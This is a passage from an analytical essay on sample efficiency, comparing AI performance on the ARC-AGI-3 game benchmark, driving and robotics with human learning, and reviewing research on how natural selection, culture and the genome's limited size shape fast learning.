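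The harness matters so much because these games depend on remembering what has already happened. OpenAI had complained about this before Astra came out, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It reported that Sol solved all six levels of one game when it could keep its reasoning, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. The effect on Astra was bigger. With the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7%, far above its best result under the Standard harness.

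Which figure to use depends on the comparison. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for ranking companies' models because all of them face the same conditions, and it believes a truly general AI should be able to cope with them. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a related complaint that Astra's best score relied on proprietary software that rival developers can't use. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because human players remember what they were thinking a move ago, whereas a model under the Standard harness is more like a player who forgets everything after each move except what is in a notebook.

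The same consideration suggests that the launch scores made the models look worse than they were. In a test described in the foundation's paper, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of one game without a special harness and 97.1% with one built by researchers at Duke University. On another game it scored 0% with and without the harness. The foundation takes this as evidence that hand-built strategies don't carry over to new games. But the result on the first game also shows that, in early 2026, the model could reason its way through at least one game if someone else organised its memory.

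### What a high score shows

The score reflects both whether a system finishes levels and how few moves it takes, so ARC Prize also compared Astra's move counts directly with people's. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, the foundation expected machines to still need many more exploratory moves than people even after they could finish the games. It now says this remains true of systems that search by brute force, but that a leading model usually plays about as efficiently as a person once it has learned how a game works.

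Astra's notes give some idea of how it does this. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what the controls did and which moves should come next. For example, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" means that the player was at (24,20) on turn 5, carrying nothing and facing west. This looks much more like working out the rules than trying things until one succeeds.

The first premise, in its simplest form, is therefore wrong about this kind of environment. People no longer need fewer trials than the best machine to learn a small, unfamiliar world with fixed rules. The premise can be defended only by counting all the text Astra was trained on before its first game. By that measure, people still need far less experience.

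Chollet's definition takes both kinds of experience into account, but the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only moves in the new game. The foundation tries to make up for this by keeping the test games secret and unusual, so that earlier training should be of little direct use. This helps only if developers haven't trained their models on large numbers of similar games. The foundation believes something like this happened with earlier versions of ARC, whether or not anyone intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on the second version, the model's reasoning used ARC's number code for colours, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta, although the prompt never mentioned ARC or the code.

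No published evidence shows that OpenAI trained Astra in this way for ARC-AGI-3, and the private games are much less like the public ones than in earlier versions. But the public games had been available for almost six months when Astra appeared, and developers had an obvious reason to practise on similar games. Systems designed for the test can do well. Faisal reports that the research group Tufa Labs won the foundation's 2026 competition for such systems with 72.56%. Some of the rise since March may therefore come from better preparation for games of this kind and some from better learning in general, but the scores don't show how much each contributed.

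The human players also had relevant experience, since most adults have played video games. One of the public games gives the player three lives, which somebody who grew up with arcade machines would recognise at once. Dubey and colleagues' results suggest that such familiarity can save a lot of time, even in games without pictures of keys or ladders.

Counting moves also leaves out how much money learning takes. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The foundation paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Machines have come to need few trials partly through heavy spending on computation. That spending is worthwhile where trials are dangerous or slow, as in a chemistry laboratory, but not where a wrong guess has no consequences.

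ARC Prize does not regard Astra's result as proof of general intelligence, and points out that the games have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike most of life. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%, but that its users were reporting failures. What a model works out during a game stays in its notes and its record of play, and its weights don't change. A person who has learned a game still has some of the skill days later, while the model has to start again unless it is given its notes.

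### Driving and robots

ARC-AGI-3 leaves out two of the hardest parts of learning in the physical world, which are making sense of a cluttered scene and acting in time. Driving needs both, and a car at 30 miles an hour covers about 13 metres every second, so a driver can't think for a minute before each turn of the wheel.

Patel argues that the companies Waymo and Tesla have needed at least three to four orders of magnitude more data for self-driving cars than a teenager needs to learn to drive, even counting the teenager's life before driving as training. This answers the usual objection to comparing that data with a teenager's 20 hours of practice, which is that the teenager has already spent some 16 years seeing and moving. At 16 waking hours a day, that is about 93,000 hours, nearly 5,000 times the driving practice.

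Taken literally, that would mean between 100 million and a billion hours of driving data. Patel gives no source for the companies' totals, and 100 million hours is more than 11,000 years of continuous driving. The figure is plausible only if it includes simulated driving or recordings from very large numbers of cars, and a company doesn't necessarily train on everything it records. On these figures, though, the objection accounts for only part of the gap. If only the lessons counted, the gap would be about seven orders of magnitude, and including the teenager's childhood reduces it to about three or four.

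The two learners don't end up with quite the same skill either. After 20 hours a teenager can pass a test but is still an inexperienced driver, and insurers charge more for that. A driverless car company needs its cars to handle situations that an individual driver may never meet, such as a mattress falling off a lorry at night, and much of its data is needed to cover those cases. A fair comparison would use the amount of data a car needs to drive as well as a new driver, which Patel's figures don't include.

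Steven Byrnes's challenge, to go from years of games, videos and books to driving a real car within thirty hours, also remains open. Astra has done something similar with grid games, which it learned in a few moves after long training on other material. ARC-AGI-3 can't settle whether the same approach would work for a car, because it doesn't test the visual perception and timing that driving requires.

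A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm or humanoid by remote control within hours, according to Patel, whereas AI systems still can't use such robots for complex, open-ended tasks after developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations. Because the person and the AI control the same machine, clumsy motors or weak grippers can't explain the whole difference.

The operator has had a lifetime of using hands and is mostly learning how the controls correspond to familiar movements. But a thirty-year-old has been awake for only about 175,000 hours. If Patel is right about the millions of hours, robot systems have already had more hours of data than the operator has been awake. Those hours may be less useful, since the data record someone else's movements, often without touch, and the machine never gets to experiment. No one can yet measure the gap in sample efficiency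 for open-ended robot work, because the machines haven't reached the operator's level of skill.

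## When natural selection favours fast learning

The second premise is that people learn quickly because natural selection gave them the means. Selection does not obviously favour learning, because a learner does badly at first. Bumblebees need practice before they can handle a new kind of flower efficiently, and some young birds die because they are not yet good at finding food. An animal born with the right behaviour avoids these losses. Learning should therefore evolve only where inherited behaviour is often wrong and experience is a good guide to what is right.

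### Two kinds of predictability

In *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019) describe a consensus that the evolution of learning depends on how predictable the environment is and how fast it changes. Selection can alter inherited behaviour only over generations. If the best food differs from one generation to the next, an inherited taste will often be wrong, so an animal that can learn has an advantage. But if the best food changes every hour, learning is no use either, because what the animal learns is out of date within the hour.

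In 1991 the behavioural ecologist David Stephens distinguished two kinds of predictability: whether the same behaviour stays best from generation to generation, and whether an animal's early experience is a good guide to the rest of its life. Natural selection favours learning most when conditions change unpredictably between generations but are largely predictable within each animal's lifetime.

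A simple case shows how the two combine. Suppose an insect can lay its eggs on oranges or pineapples. Orange is the better choice in a fraction *p* of generations, where *p* is at least a half, and the insect's own experience points to the better fruit with probability *r*. An insect born to prefer orange chooses correctly with probability *p*, and one that learns chooses correctly with probability *r*. If learning also has a cost *c*, measured on the same scale, then learning does better when

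*r* − *c* > *p*

With *r* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.05, learning easily beats an inherited preference if each fruit is equally likely to be the better one in each generation (*p* = 0.5), but loses if orange is better 95% of the time, even though experience is just as reliable. If experience is no better than a guess, learning never beats an inherited preference, however much the world changes.

*Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference* (Dunlap and Stephens, 2009) tested the idea on fruit flies by varying, over 30 generations, how reliable a fly's experience was and how consistently the same choice was best. According to Dunlap-Lehtilä's doctoral thesis, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (2009), which includes this work, the two factors together determined whether learning evolved. The popular idea that a changing world produces clever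 animals is therefore too simple, because it leaves out how reliable experience is.

The thesis also describes an experiment that varied the reliability of smells and colours separately. After 40 generations, flies from populations with reliable smells learned better about smells than about colours, and flies from populations with reliable colours did the reverse. Other animals show similar specialisation. In a 1966 study, rats learned to avoid a sweet drink that was followed by sickness, but not one that was followed by an electric shock to the feet.

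These results complicate the second premise. Selection made flies and rats quick to learn about the things that had been useful to learn about, which is a narrower ability than learning quickly in general. People learn things that none of their ancestors encountered, such as chess and driving, so either human learning is unusually broad or these new skills draw on older specialised abilities.

### The price of learning ability

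Selection can also improve learning quickly. In *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, Mery and Kawecki (2002) bred flies for 51 generations under conditions meant to favour learning. Each generation could lay eggs on orange or pineapple food, one of which contained bitter quinine for the first three hours. The researchers then replaced both foods with fresh dishes without quinine, waited three hours, and bred the next generation from eggs laid after that on the fruit that had not been bitter. Flies that learned and remembered which fruit to avoid left more offspring. The bitter fruit changed every generation, so an inherited taste for orange would help in one generation and hurt in the next.

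*Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery, 2003) reports that the flies' learning improved markedly within 20 generations, or about nine months. Compared with flies that had been through the same routine without the quinine, the selected flies learned faster and remembered longer. They also did better when the lesson involved sugar instead of a bitter taste.

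If better learning was so easy to produce, there must have been a reason wild flies didn't already have it. Mery and Kawecki looked for one in a 2003 study, which is also included in Mery's thesis. They put 10 eggs from a selected or comparison line in a small vial with 10 eggs from a standard laboratory strain, whose white eyes made the adults easy to tell apart. Each vial contained 125, 50 or 25 milligrams of yeast. They then counted how many flies of each kind survived to adulthood.

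With plenty of yeast, about 70% of the larvae survived in every line, with no difference between good and poor learners. With 50 or 25 milligrams of yeast, the good learners competed worse. They still did after the separate lines were crossed with one another, which rules out inbreeding as the cause. The larvae had not had to learn anything about oranges or quinine, so the good learners were at a disadvantage because of an ability they hadn't used. Other experiments in the thesis found a further disadvantage when flies did use it.

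Mery thinks the most likely explanation is that the genes that improve learning also reduce the ability to compete, perhaps by diverting resources to the nervous system. But the experiment did not identify the mechanism, and he could not completely rule out that the harm came from neighbouring genes that happened to spread along with the useful ones. Either way, selection doesn't make animals learn as fast as possible. It favours faster learning only until further improvement would reduce an animal's total number of offspring, and for larvae short of food that point comes early. The human brain uses a great deal of energy, so if the same reasoning applies to people, something about human life must have made learning unusually valuable.

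### Hinton and Nowlan's simulation

Evolution produces learning, but learning can also affect how evolution proceeds. Hinton and Nowlan (1987) showed this in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* with a deliberately extreme example. An imaginary animal has a small neural network with 20 possible connections, each either present or absent, which allows 2²⁰ (1,048,576) arrangements. Exactly one arrangement helps the animal to reproduce, and the others are equally useless. An animal with 19 correct connections does no better than one with none, so selection cannot favour animals that are nearly right.

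Hinton and Nowlan gave each connection a gene with three possible values. A 1 fixes the connection correctly, a 0 fixes it wrongly, and a ? leaves it to learning. The animal learns by guessing a random combination of settings for its ? connections on each trial, and it stops if it finds the correct network. The population has 1,000 animals, and each gets up to 1,000 trials. At the start, half the genes are ?, a quarter are 1 and a quarter are 0.

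An animal that succeeds on trial *i* has a fitness of

*F* = 1 + 19 × (1000 − *i*) / 1000

An animal born with the correct network scores 20, and one that never finds it scores 1. Animals with higher scores are more likely to become parents. Each offspring inherits a mixture of its two parents' original genes, but none of what the parents learned.

A single 0 makes success impossible. For animals without any, the chance of success depends on how many settings they have to learn. Harvey (1993), in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks*, calculated the fitness that such animals can expect:

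| Settings left to learning | Combinations to search | Expected fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1.0 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.9 |
| 8 | 256 | 15.2 |
| 5 | 32 | 19.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 20.0 |

Without learning, only the last row would score above 1. With learning, each additional correct gene halves the number of combinations left to search, so the animal succeeds sooner and has more offspring. Selection can therefore favour each additional correct gene, not just the complete set. Hinton and Nowlan compare this to looking for a needle in a haystack when someone tells you that you are getting close.

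The population improves slowly at first. Only about three of the first 1,000 animals have no 0s, and they typically have about 13 settings to learn. An animal with 13 to learn has roughly a one in nine chance of finding the answer in its lifetime. Harvey found that very successful animals usually appeared between generations 5 and 15, after which their genes spread rapidly. Houghton (2024) says in *Cooperation as well as learning* that the 0s disappear from the original simulation by about generation 20.

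By then the animals learn far faster than their ancestors did, but only because they inherit more of the answer. They still learn by random guessing, so someone who saw only the last generation might wrongly credit a clever method. People's fast learning could also come partly from what they inherit. If it does, copying how people learn would bring much less than copying what they know at birth, though how much they can know at birth depends on how much a genome can hold.

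### Why some settings stay learnable

In the original simulation, the settings never all become innate. Houghton puts the final mixture at about 45% ? and 55% 1, which leaves about nine of the 20 settings to learning. Hinton and Nowlan explain that fixing the last few brings little advantage, because an animal can find them in a few guesses. The table supports this when few settings are learnable, since an animal with five has a fitness only 3% below the maximum.

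This explanation alone doesn't account for as many as nine learnable settings. *How to Shift Bias* gives the average fitness after 50 generations as about 11.6, almost exactly what Harvey calculated for an animal with nine learnable settings. Animals with every setting fixed would score 20, so they should still have a large advantage. When Harvey ran the simulation himself, 20 times for 500 generations each, the share of ? settings ended between 6% and 20%. He could not explain the original 45% and suggested that the hand-drawn graph may have been only rough.

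Harvey attributes the remaining ? settings largely to chance. Within about ten generations of the first big success, half or more of all the genes in the population descend from that one animal, so any ? it happened to have spreads too. Random variation in who breeds can then remove the last 1 at that position, and because the simulation has no mutation, the innate answer can never return. An ability may therefore remain learned because learning it takes little effort, or because of an accident in one ancestor, and neither reason implies that learning is the best arrangement.

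### The Baldwin effect

Biologists call this interaction between learning and evolution the Baldwin effect, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896. Suppose a new poisonous red berry appears on an island. Birds that quickly learn to avoid it leave more young, so learning ability spreads. Some birds also happen to be born slightly wary of red, so they need fewer bad experiences to learn. If the berry stays poisonous for long enough, birds may eventually avoid it without having to learn. This happens because selection favours genes that reduce how much birds need to learn, not because birds inherit what their parents learned.

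This affects estimates of how much computation evolution's search required. The LessWrong post discussed earlier counts each organism's whole life as one trial. Hinton and Nowlan argue that, in a hard search, a single learning trial can be almost as useful to evolution as producing and testing a new organism. Evolution may then have needed fewer organisms than it would have without learning. But repeating the search on a computer would require simulating the learning within each life, so each life would take more computation.

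Later work weakened some of Hinton and Nowlan's claims. They had said that evolution without learning never solved the problem, partly because mating would break up a good set of genes before it could spread. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, ran the search without learning, starting with half the genes correct, and the right network took over in 14 of 100 runs within 150 generations. They also calculated that a perfect animal mating with a random partner produces a perfect offspring about one time in 19. Because a perfect animal has 20 times the fitness of the others, it can expect slightly more than one perfect offspring, which is enough for the genes to spread.

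A different criticism, in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* (Fontanari and Santos, 2017), is that the original runs showed only that selection favours the ability to learn, because they ended with many ? settings still in the population. The full effect requires the innate answer to replace the learned one. Fontanari and Santos ran the simulation until all the animals had the same genes. With learning, the fully correct set took over in about 17% of runs, compared with their estimate of about one in 10 million without learning.

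This result is compatible with the earlier study's 14% because the two started from different populations. Fontanari and Santos began with a quarter of the genes correct, as Hinton and Nowlan did, so a random animal is perfect about once in a trillion instead of once in a million. Learning helps enormously when correct genes are rare, but Fontanari and Santos found that it lowers the odds when correct genes are common and learnable settings are scarce.

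Flies also give a mixed result. Mery's thesis reports an experiment in which the same fruit was the right choice in every generation, so that an innate preference for it could evolve. The chance to learn sped up this evolution in some cases and slowed it in others. Kawecki, in *Evolutionary ecology of learning*, calls this the first direct evidence for both effects. Learning can slow evolution because two flies with different inherited tastes do equally well if both learn the right choice, so selection favours neither.

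Santos and colleagues wrote in 2014 that convincing evidence of the Baldwin effect in nature was still lacking. Hinton and Nowlan themselves said that the effect would matter little if selection could already solve natural problems through gradual improvements, and Fontanari and Santos think that real organs and abilities can nearly always evolve this way. The second premise doesn't depend on the Baldwin effect, because selection can favour fast learners whether or not what they learn becomes innate.

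### What selection favoured in humans

The experiments show when learning should evolve, but flies, rats and people have all evolved some ability to learn. It is harder to explain why that ability evolved so much further in people. Researchers have proposed at least four explanations.

The palaeoanthropologist Richard Potts argues that an unstable climate may have favoured flexible animals over specialists. East Africa swung repeatedly between wet and dry while human ancestors lived there. This fits Stephens's condition that inherited behaviour should often be wrong. But a change that takes thousands of years may be slow enough for genetic evolution to keep up, and many other animals lived through the same swings without becoming anything like humans.

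Another possibility is competition within the group. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey suggested in 1976 that primates needed their intelligence mainly for dealing with one another. This could explain why the pressure continued, since rivals, unlike a climate, get cleverer in response. Robin Dunbar later found that primates living in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain. However, Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species in 2017 and found that diet predicted brain size better than social life did.

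A long, protected childhood might also be important. *Rethinking supervised learning* (Hernandez-Garcia, 2020) cites a proposal by Natalie Uomini and colleagues that extended parenting was pivotal in the evolution of cognition, in crows and their relatives as well as in people. Inexperience is a drawback of learning for a bumblebee, but parents who feed and guard their young make up for much of it. This explains how human ancestors could survive while learning so much, but not what made the learning worthwhile. A long childhood may also be a result of heavy dependence on learning instead of its cause.

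The last explanation is that people evolved to learn from each other. A child who copies a competent adult avoids many of the mistakes that the adult, or the adult's own teachers, made. In models by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, copying works best when the world changes too fast for genetic evolution to keep up but slowly enough for the previous generation's knowledge to remain useful. This condition resembles Stephens's, except that the learner draws on a community's experience instead of only its own.

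Houghton's simulation illustrates how a group might make up for what its members lack. He removed learning from Hinton and Nowlan's model and put the animals in random groups of four. A group succeeded if, for each of the 20 genes, at least one member had the correct setting. The average number of correct genes per animal rose rapidly from six to 16 and then more slowly towards 20. Houghton calls the model simple "to the point of caricature", and it doesn't include teaching, but it shows that cooperation, like learning within one brain, can make partial solutions useful, so that selection can improve them gradually.

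These explanations could all be partly right, and nobody can rerun human evolution without one of the pressures, as Dunlap and Stephens did with flies. But they suggest that different abilities should set people apart. People should stand out early at physical problems if the main pressure was the physical environment, and first at social problems if it was other people.

### Comparing children with apes

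Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, published in *Science* in 2007. They gave the same set of tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. The physical tasks included keeping track of a hidden reward, comparing quantities and using a stick as a tool. The social tasks included following someone's gaze, understanding a pointing gesture and copying a demonstrated solution.

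The children and chimpanzees did about equally well on the physical tasks. On the social tasks, the children succeeded about three quarters of the time and both kinds of ape about a third. This suggests that human toddlers do not have a general advantage in intelligence over apes. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that people have specialised social skills that develop early, and that these let children acquire the rest of their culture's knowledge.

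The comparison has some weaknesses. The experimenters were human, so only the apes had to read the gestures of another species. The children had also spent two years with adults who pointed at things and named them, so the result cannot show how much of their advantage was inborn. And equal scores at two and a half are weak evidence of how quickly each group would learn something new. But if selection had mainly improved physical reasoning in people, it would be surprising to find so little sign of it at that age.

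### When the foundation is partly a society

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has made the best-known case that human success depends on cumulative culture, knowledge that grows as each generation learns it from the last and sometimes improves it. Patel summarised the theory with the example of Arctic seal hunting. A hunter has to make the bait, find the seal and process the meat so that it isn't poisonous. One person couldn't reason out so many steps, so a young hunter has to begin by copying elders.

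In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), Henrich gives examples of explorers who had healthy brains but lacked local knowledge. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of supplies in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. Burke and Wills ate nardoo, a fern the Yandruwandha also ate, but did not prepare it in the way that makes it safe. They grew weaker although they were eating plenty, and both men died.

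Copying of this kind has to be faithful, because the learner often can't tell which steps matter. In a 2005 study, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and children how to get a reward out of a box, and included some pointless actions. When a transparent box let the chimpanzees see that these actions did nothing, they tended to skip them, while the children kept copying them. Skipping them is more efficient for that box, but copying every step would be safer when preparing nardoo.

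If Henrich is right, the second premise overstates the role of natural selection. Selection made people good at learning from one another, but people themselves worked out most of what they teach. Even the teenager's 20 hours of driving practice depend on other people's knowledge. An instructor explains which pedal is the brake, and engineers designed the car and the road signs for human beings.

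Building on human cognition therefore means building partly on human society, including its languages, teachers, tools and enough people to keep the knowledge in use. An enhanced person who grew up without these might learn many things slowly despite having an excellent brain. Designers could also use some of what society provides without copying a brain, since people have written part of it down.

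But teaching helps only a learner who is able to use it. The small language models in the BabyLM challenge could not reliably learn a task from written instructions, which a child can often do after hearing the rules once. Chimpanzees raised in human homes did not acquire language as children do, even when their keepers taught them signs to get around the difficulty of speech. Equally, a deaf child whose family doesn't sign struggles to develop language despite having a human brain. Human learning speed seems to depend on both a human brain and teaching from other people.

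### Sutton's dissent

Richard Sutton thinks this account puts too much weight on imitation. He told Patel that infants wave their hands and move their eyes without any examples of which movements to make. In his view, psychologists have identified basic animal learning processes for prediction and for trial-and-error control, but none for imitation. When Patel described Henrich's account of seal hunting, Sutton accepted it but called cultural learning "a small thing on top of" these older processes. Patel argued that we need to explain what distinguishes people from other animals, which can't go to the moon or make semiconductors. Sutton replied that someone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

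Sutton's point is strongest for the early months. A baby who tries to copy a word can hear the target but still has to discover which movements of the tongue produce it. His broader claim that animals don't learn from examples of the right behaviour is harder to defend. Hernandez-Garcia notes that parents point at objects and name them, which gives a child something close to a labelled example. He also cites evidence that young zebra finches learn their song partly from the reactions of adult females. This is trial and error, as Sutton would expect, but the feedback comes from another bird, so learning from others and learning from consequences can be the same process.

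Culture may have required only modest changes to an ape's brain, yet it decided whether people in the Australian interior lived or starved, so whether it counts as a small addition depends on the measure. This fits Herrmann and colleagues' results, in which toddlers reasoned about the physical world about as well as chimpanzees but had much better social skills.

Sutton's view raises a different problem for the argument. If the part that was hardest to evolve is one that people share with squirrels, then the hard-to-evolve means in the third premise are not especially human. An engineer who wanted to avoid having to find them again would have no particular reason to start from a person rather than any other mammal.

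## What the genome can pass on to a newborn brain

Natural selection can affect how people learn only through what parents pass on biologically, and nearly all of that is in the genome. The human genome has a known length, which limits how much it could specify about a newborn's brain. This limit rules out some ideas about what people inherit. It also matters for the third premise, because a short recipe may be easier to rediscover than a long one.

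### How much information a genome holds

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each position holds one of four chemical letters, which takes two bits to record, so the whole genome takes 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. *Lost in translation* compares this to the contents of an old compact disc. Patel, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, gives the size as three gigabytes. A text file of the genome would be about that size because it would use eight bits for each letter.

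A complete list of the brain's wiring would take up far more space than the genome has. In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) assumes 100 billion neurons with at least 1,000 synapses (connections) each, or at least 100 trillion synapses in total. For each synapse, the list would have to identify the neuron at the far end. That takes log₂(10¹¹) bits, or about 37, since each bit halves the number of candidates.

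| What is stored | Bits | Compared with the genome |
|---|---|---|
| The whole human genome | 6.2 × 10⁹ | 1 |
| One bit for each synapse | 10¹⁴ | 16,000 times |
| The target of each synapse | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | 600,000 times |

Zador puts the shortfall at six orders of magnitude or more, which is slightly too high, but his conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure. Even one bit per synapse, which *Lost in translation* calls implausibly low, would take 16,000 genomes to store. The genome also can't devote all its space to the brain, because it has to carry instructions for building other organs, such as the liver, and for keeping cells alive.

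The worm *C. elegans* doesn't have this problem. It has only 302 neurons, so a table with an entry for every possible pair has about 91,000 entries, and its genome of about 200 million bits has plenty of room for that. Worms of the same inbred strain do have largely the same wiring. *Lost in translation* concludes that in humans, by contrast, much of the brain's functional architecture must differ from one person to the next.

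By this calculation, the genome is too small to list the brain's connections one by one, but it could still hold a rule for generating them. The short rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours", for example, specifies a grid of any size. The cortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain, seems to consist largely of similar circuits repeated many times, and a short rule can produce that kind of structure. The genome can therefore specify a very large brain as long as its wiring is regular enough.

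Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck and suggests that it may be useful, because it favours general wiring rules over details that suited one ancestor. He points out that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as the human one, so evolution could have given people a bigger genome. This is weak evidence, because much of the lungfish's extra DNA consists of repeated sequences, which add little information.

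### Behaviour that animals don't have to learn

Zador also claims that most animal behaviour is innate, which may seem hard to reconcile with so small a genome. His best example is a study of deer mice. Closely related species dig burrows of very different lengths and shapes. When a mother of one species raises pups of another, the pups grow up to dig burrows like those of their biological parents, so they can't have copied the design from their foster mother.

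Other animals have too little time to learn much. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. Zador contrasts this with an AI system that learned to answer questions about pictures from more than ten million labelled examples. A child would need a labelled answer every two seconds she was awake for a year to receive as many. She also gets a lot of unlabelled experience, and many AI researchers think a powerful enough algorithm could learn from that. Zador doubts any algorithm could do so in the time a colt has.

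Innate behaviour also spares an animal the disadvantage of performing poorly while it learns. Zador argues that learning is therefore worthwhile only if it eventually leads to greater ability. For example, a fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit grows.

In many cases, an animal inherits a framework and learns what goes in it. Rats have "place cells", neurons that become active when the rat is in a particular spot. Young rats form these the first time they explore outside the nest, so they don't need practice to start making a map, but the map depends on where they are. Monkeys raised without seeing any faces prefer faces when they first see them, but still have to learn who is who.

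The rats are better evidence for the second premise than the colt, because their brains begin mapping a new place immediately, which is an inherited means of learning. The colt inherits the skill of walking within hours of birth, which tells us little about how fast it will learn anything else. Zador also calls people an outlier because they spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal. The share of behaviour that is innate in spiders or mice is therefore a poor guide to the share in humans.

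Zador nevertheless thinks that the human brain uses no fundamental principles that a mouse's brain lacks, and that reason and language may have been fairly easy to add. This resembles Sutton's remark about squirrels, but the two disagree about what the animals have in common, with Sutton emphasising a way of learning and Zador emphasising inborn wiring.

### Generating a large network from a small one

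Zador and his colleagues later built a working model of the genomic bottleneck (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*). They used small neural networks as the "genome" to generate all the weights of a much larger network, the "brain". They then tested how well the large network performed before it had any training of its own.

One task was to recognise handwritten digits. The large network has 784 inputs, one for each pixel, followed by 800 neurons in a middle layer and 10 outputs, one for each digit. It has 636,010 adjustable numbers. The researchers gave every neuron a label of ten binary digits. To set the connection between two neurons, a small network takes in both labels and outputs the strength of their connection. Repeating this for every pair fills in the whole large network. The small networks therefore store a rule for calculating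 strengths from labels, rather than the strengths themselves.

To find a good rule, the researchers repeated four steps 500 times:

1. Train the large network briefly on 10,000 images. In the first round it starts with random weights.
2. Train the small networks to reproduce the large network's new weights as closely as they can.
3. Use the small networks to generate a full set of weights.
4. Put those weights into the large network, in place of the ones it had learned, and start the next round.

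The small networks can't copy everything, so mainly regular patterns are carried over from round to round. The large network gradually settles on a solution that works and is simple enough to pass on.

| Task | Compression | Accuracy before training | Accuracy of an ordinary network after full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
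| Small colour photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Both tasks have ten categories, so random guessing would score 10%. On the video game BeamRider, the large network played almost as well from its first game as a trained network did, even with about 3,500-fold compression.

These ratios are far below 600,000. Shuvaev and colleagues argue that the minimum size of the small network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so much higher ratios should be possible in bigger networks, but nobody has shown this for anything as large as a brain. Artificial networks are also easy to compress, since engineers can often delete 90% of the weights with little loss of accuracy. The experiment shows that a short rule can hold a useful skill, but it can't show that real genomes hold such skills, particularly as the method copies what each "brain" learned back into the "genome", which biological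 inheritance doesn't do.

The effect on learning speed was smaller than the researchers expected. On the photographs, networks that started from generated weights had a head start but then improved at the same rate as any other network. A head start still improves sample efficiency on that task, because the network needs less experience to learn it. Whether it helps with a new task depends on how similar that task is to the original. Networks with weights generated for digits learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than a network with random weights. But networks with weights generated for photographs learned to read house numbers in about one pass through the training images instead of 20. Copying all the original weights worked equally well but required 92 times as many numbers.

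This supports the second premise, but only for problems that resemble the ancestral ones, where a compact inheritance can make learning up to 20 times faster. Compression makes an ability small enough to inherit, but discovering that ability can still take a lot of training. The digit network that scored 94% "at birth" was the product of 500 rounds with 10,000 images each, or five million image presentations.

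### Knowledge of objects, agents, number and space

Researchers disagree about what the human genome's wiring rules provide. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke has long argued that infants begin with "core knowledge" of objects, agents, number and space. For instance, they expect an object to hold together and to keep existing when hidden. Chollet designed his ARC puzzles around a similar list. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of current AI, argues that people and capable machines both need a lot of innate machinery, including ways to represent causes and manipulate symbols.

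Much of the evidence comes from how long babies look at things. In a 1985 study by Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman, five-month-olds watched a screen swing backwards towards a box it had hidden. They looked longer when the screen seemed to pass straight through the box than when it stopped, as if the first event surprised them. But a five-month-old has been awake for well over a thousand hours and could have learned something about solid objects. To test what is innate, researchers would need a newborn whose entire visual experience they knew, and they can't raise a baby that way.

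### Raising chicks with a single object

Justin Wood, now at Indiana University, hatched chicks in darkness and kept each one alone in a chamber with display screens on two walls. For the first week, each chick saw only one object, a computer-generated shape that turned back and forth through 60 degrees. Chicks imprint on the first conspicuous thing they see and try to stay near it. In the second week, Wood showed the familiar object on one screen and an unfamiliar one on the other, and recorded which screen the chick spent more time near.

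The 35 chicks recognised their object from the familiar angle and from 11 new ones. This is difficult because turning the object could change the image more than swapping it for the other object did. The chicks therefore seem to have already known something about three-dimensional shapes. Vision networks, by contrast, usually train on millions of images of thousands of kinds of objects.

Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, gave artificial networks visual experience matching the chicks'. They recreated the chambers in a video game engine, moved a virtual camera around as a chick might move, and trained networks on the resulting images. All the networks in the main experiment were convolutional, meaning they were wired to process nearby pixels together and to treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears.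 Across five learning methods, the networks' average accuracy on new views ranged from 68.5% to 82.6%, where guessing would score 50%.

The researchers then separated the effect of this wiring from the effect of learning. An untrained network with 10 layers scored 60.1%, and an untrained one with 34 layers scored 76.1%, so the built-in structure accounted for much of the performance without any learning. After training by the best method, the 34-layer network improved by only 4.2 points, while the 10-layer one reached 88.9%, so learning made up for the structure the smaller network lacked.

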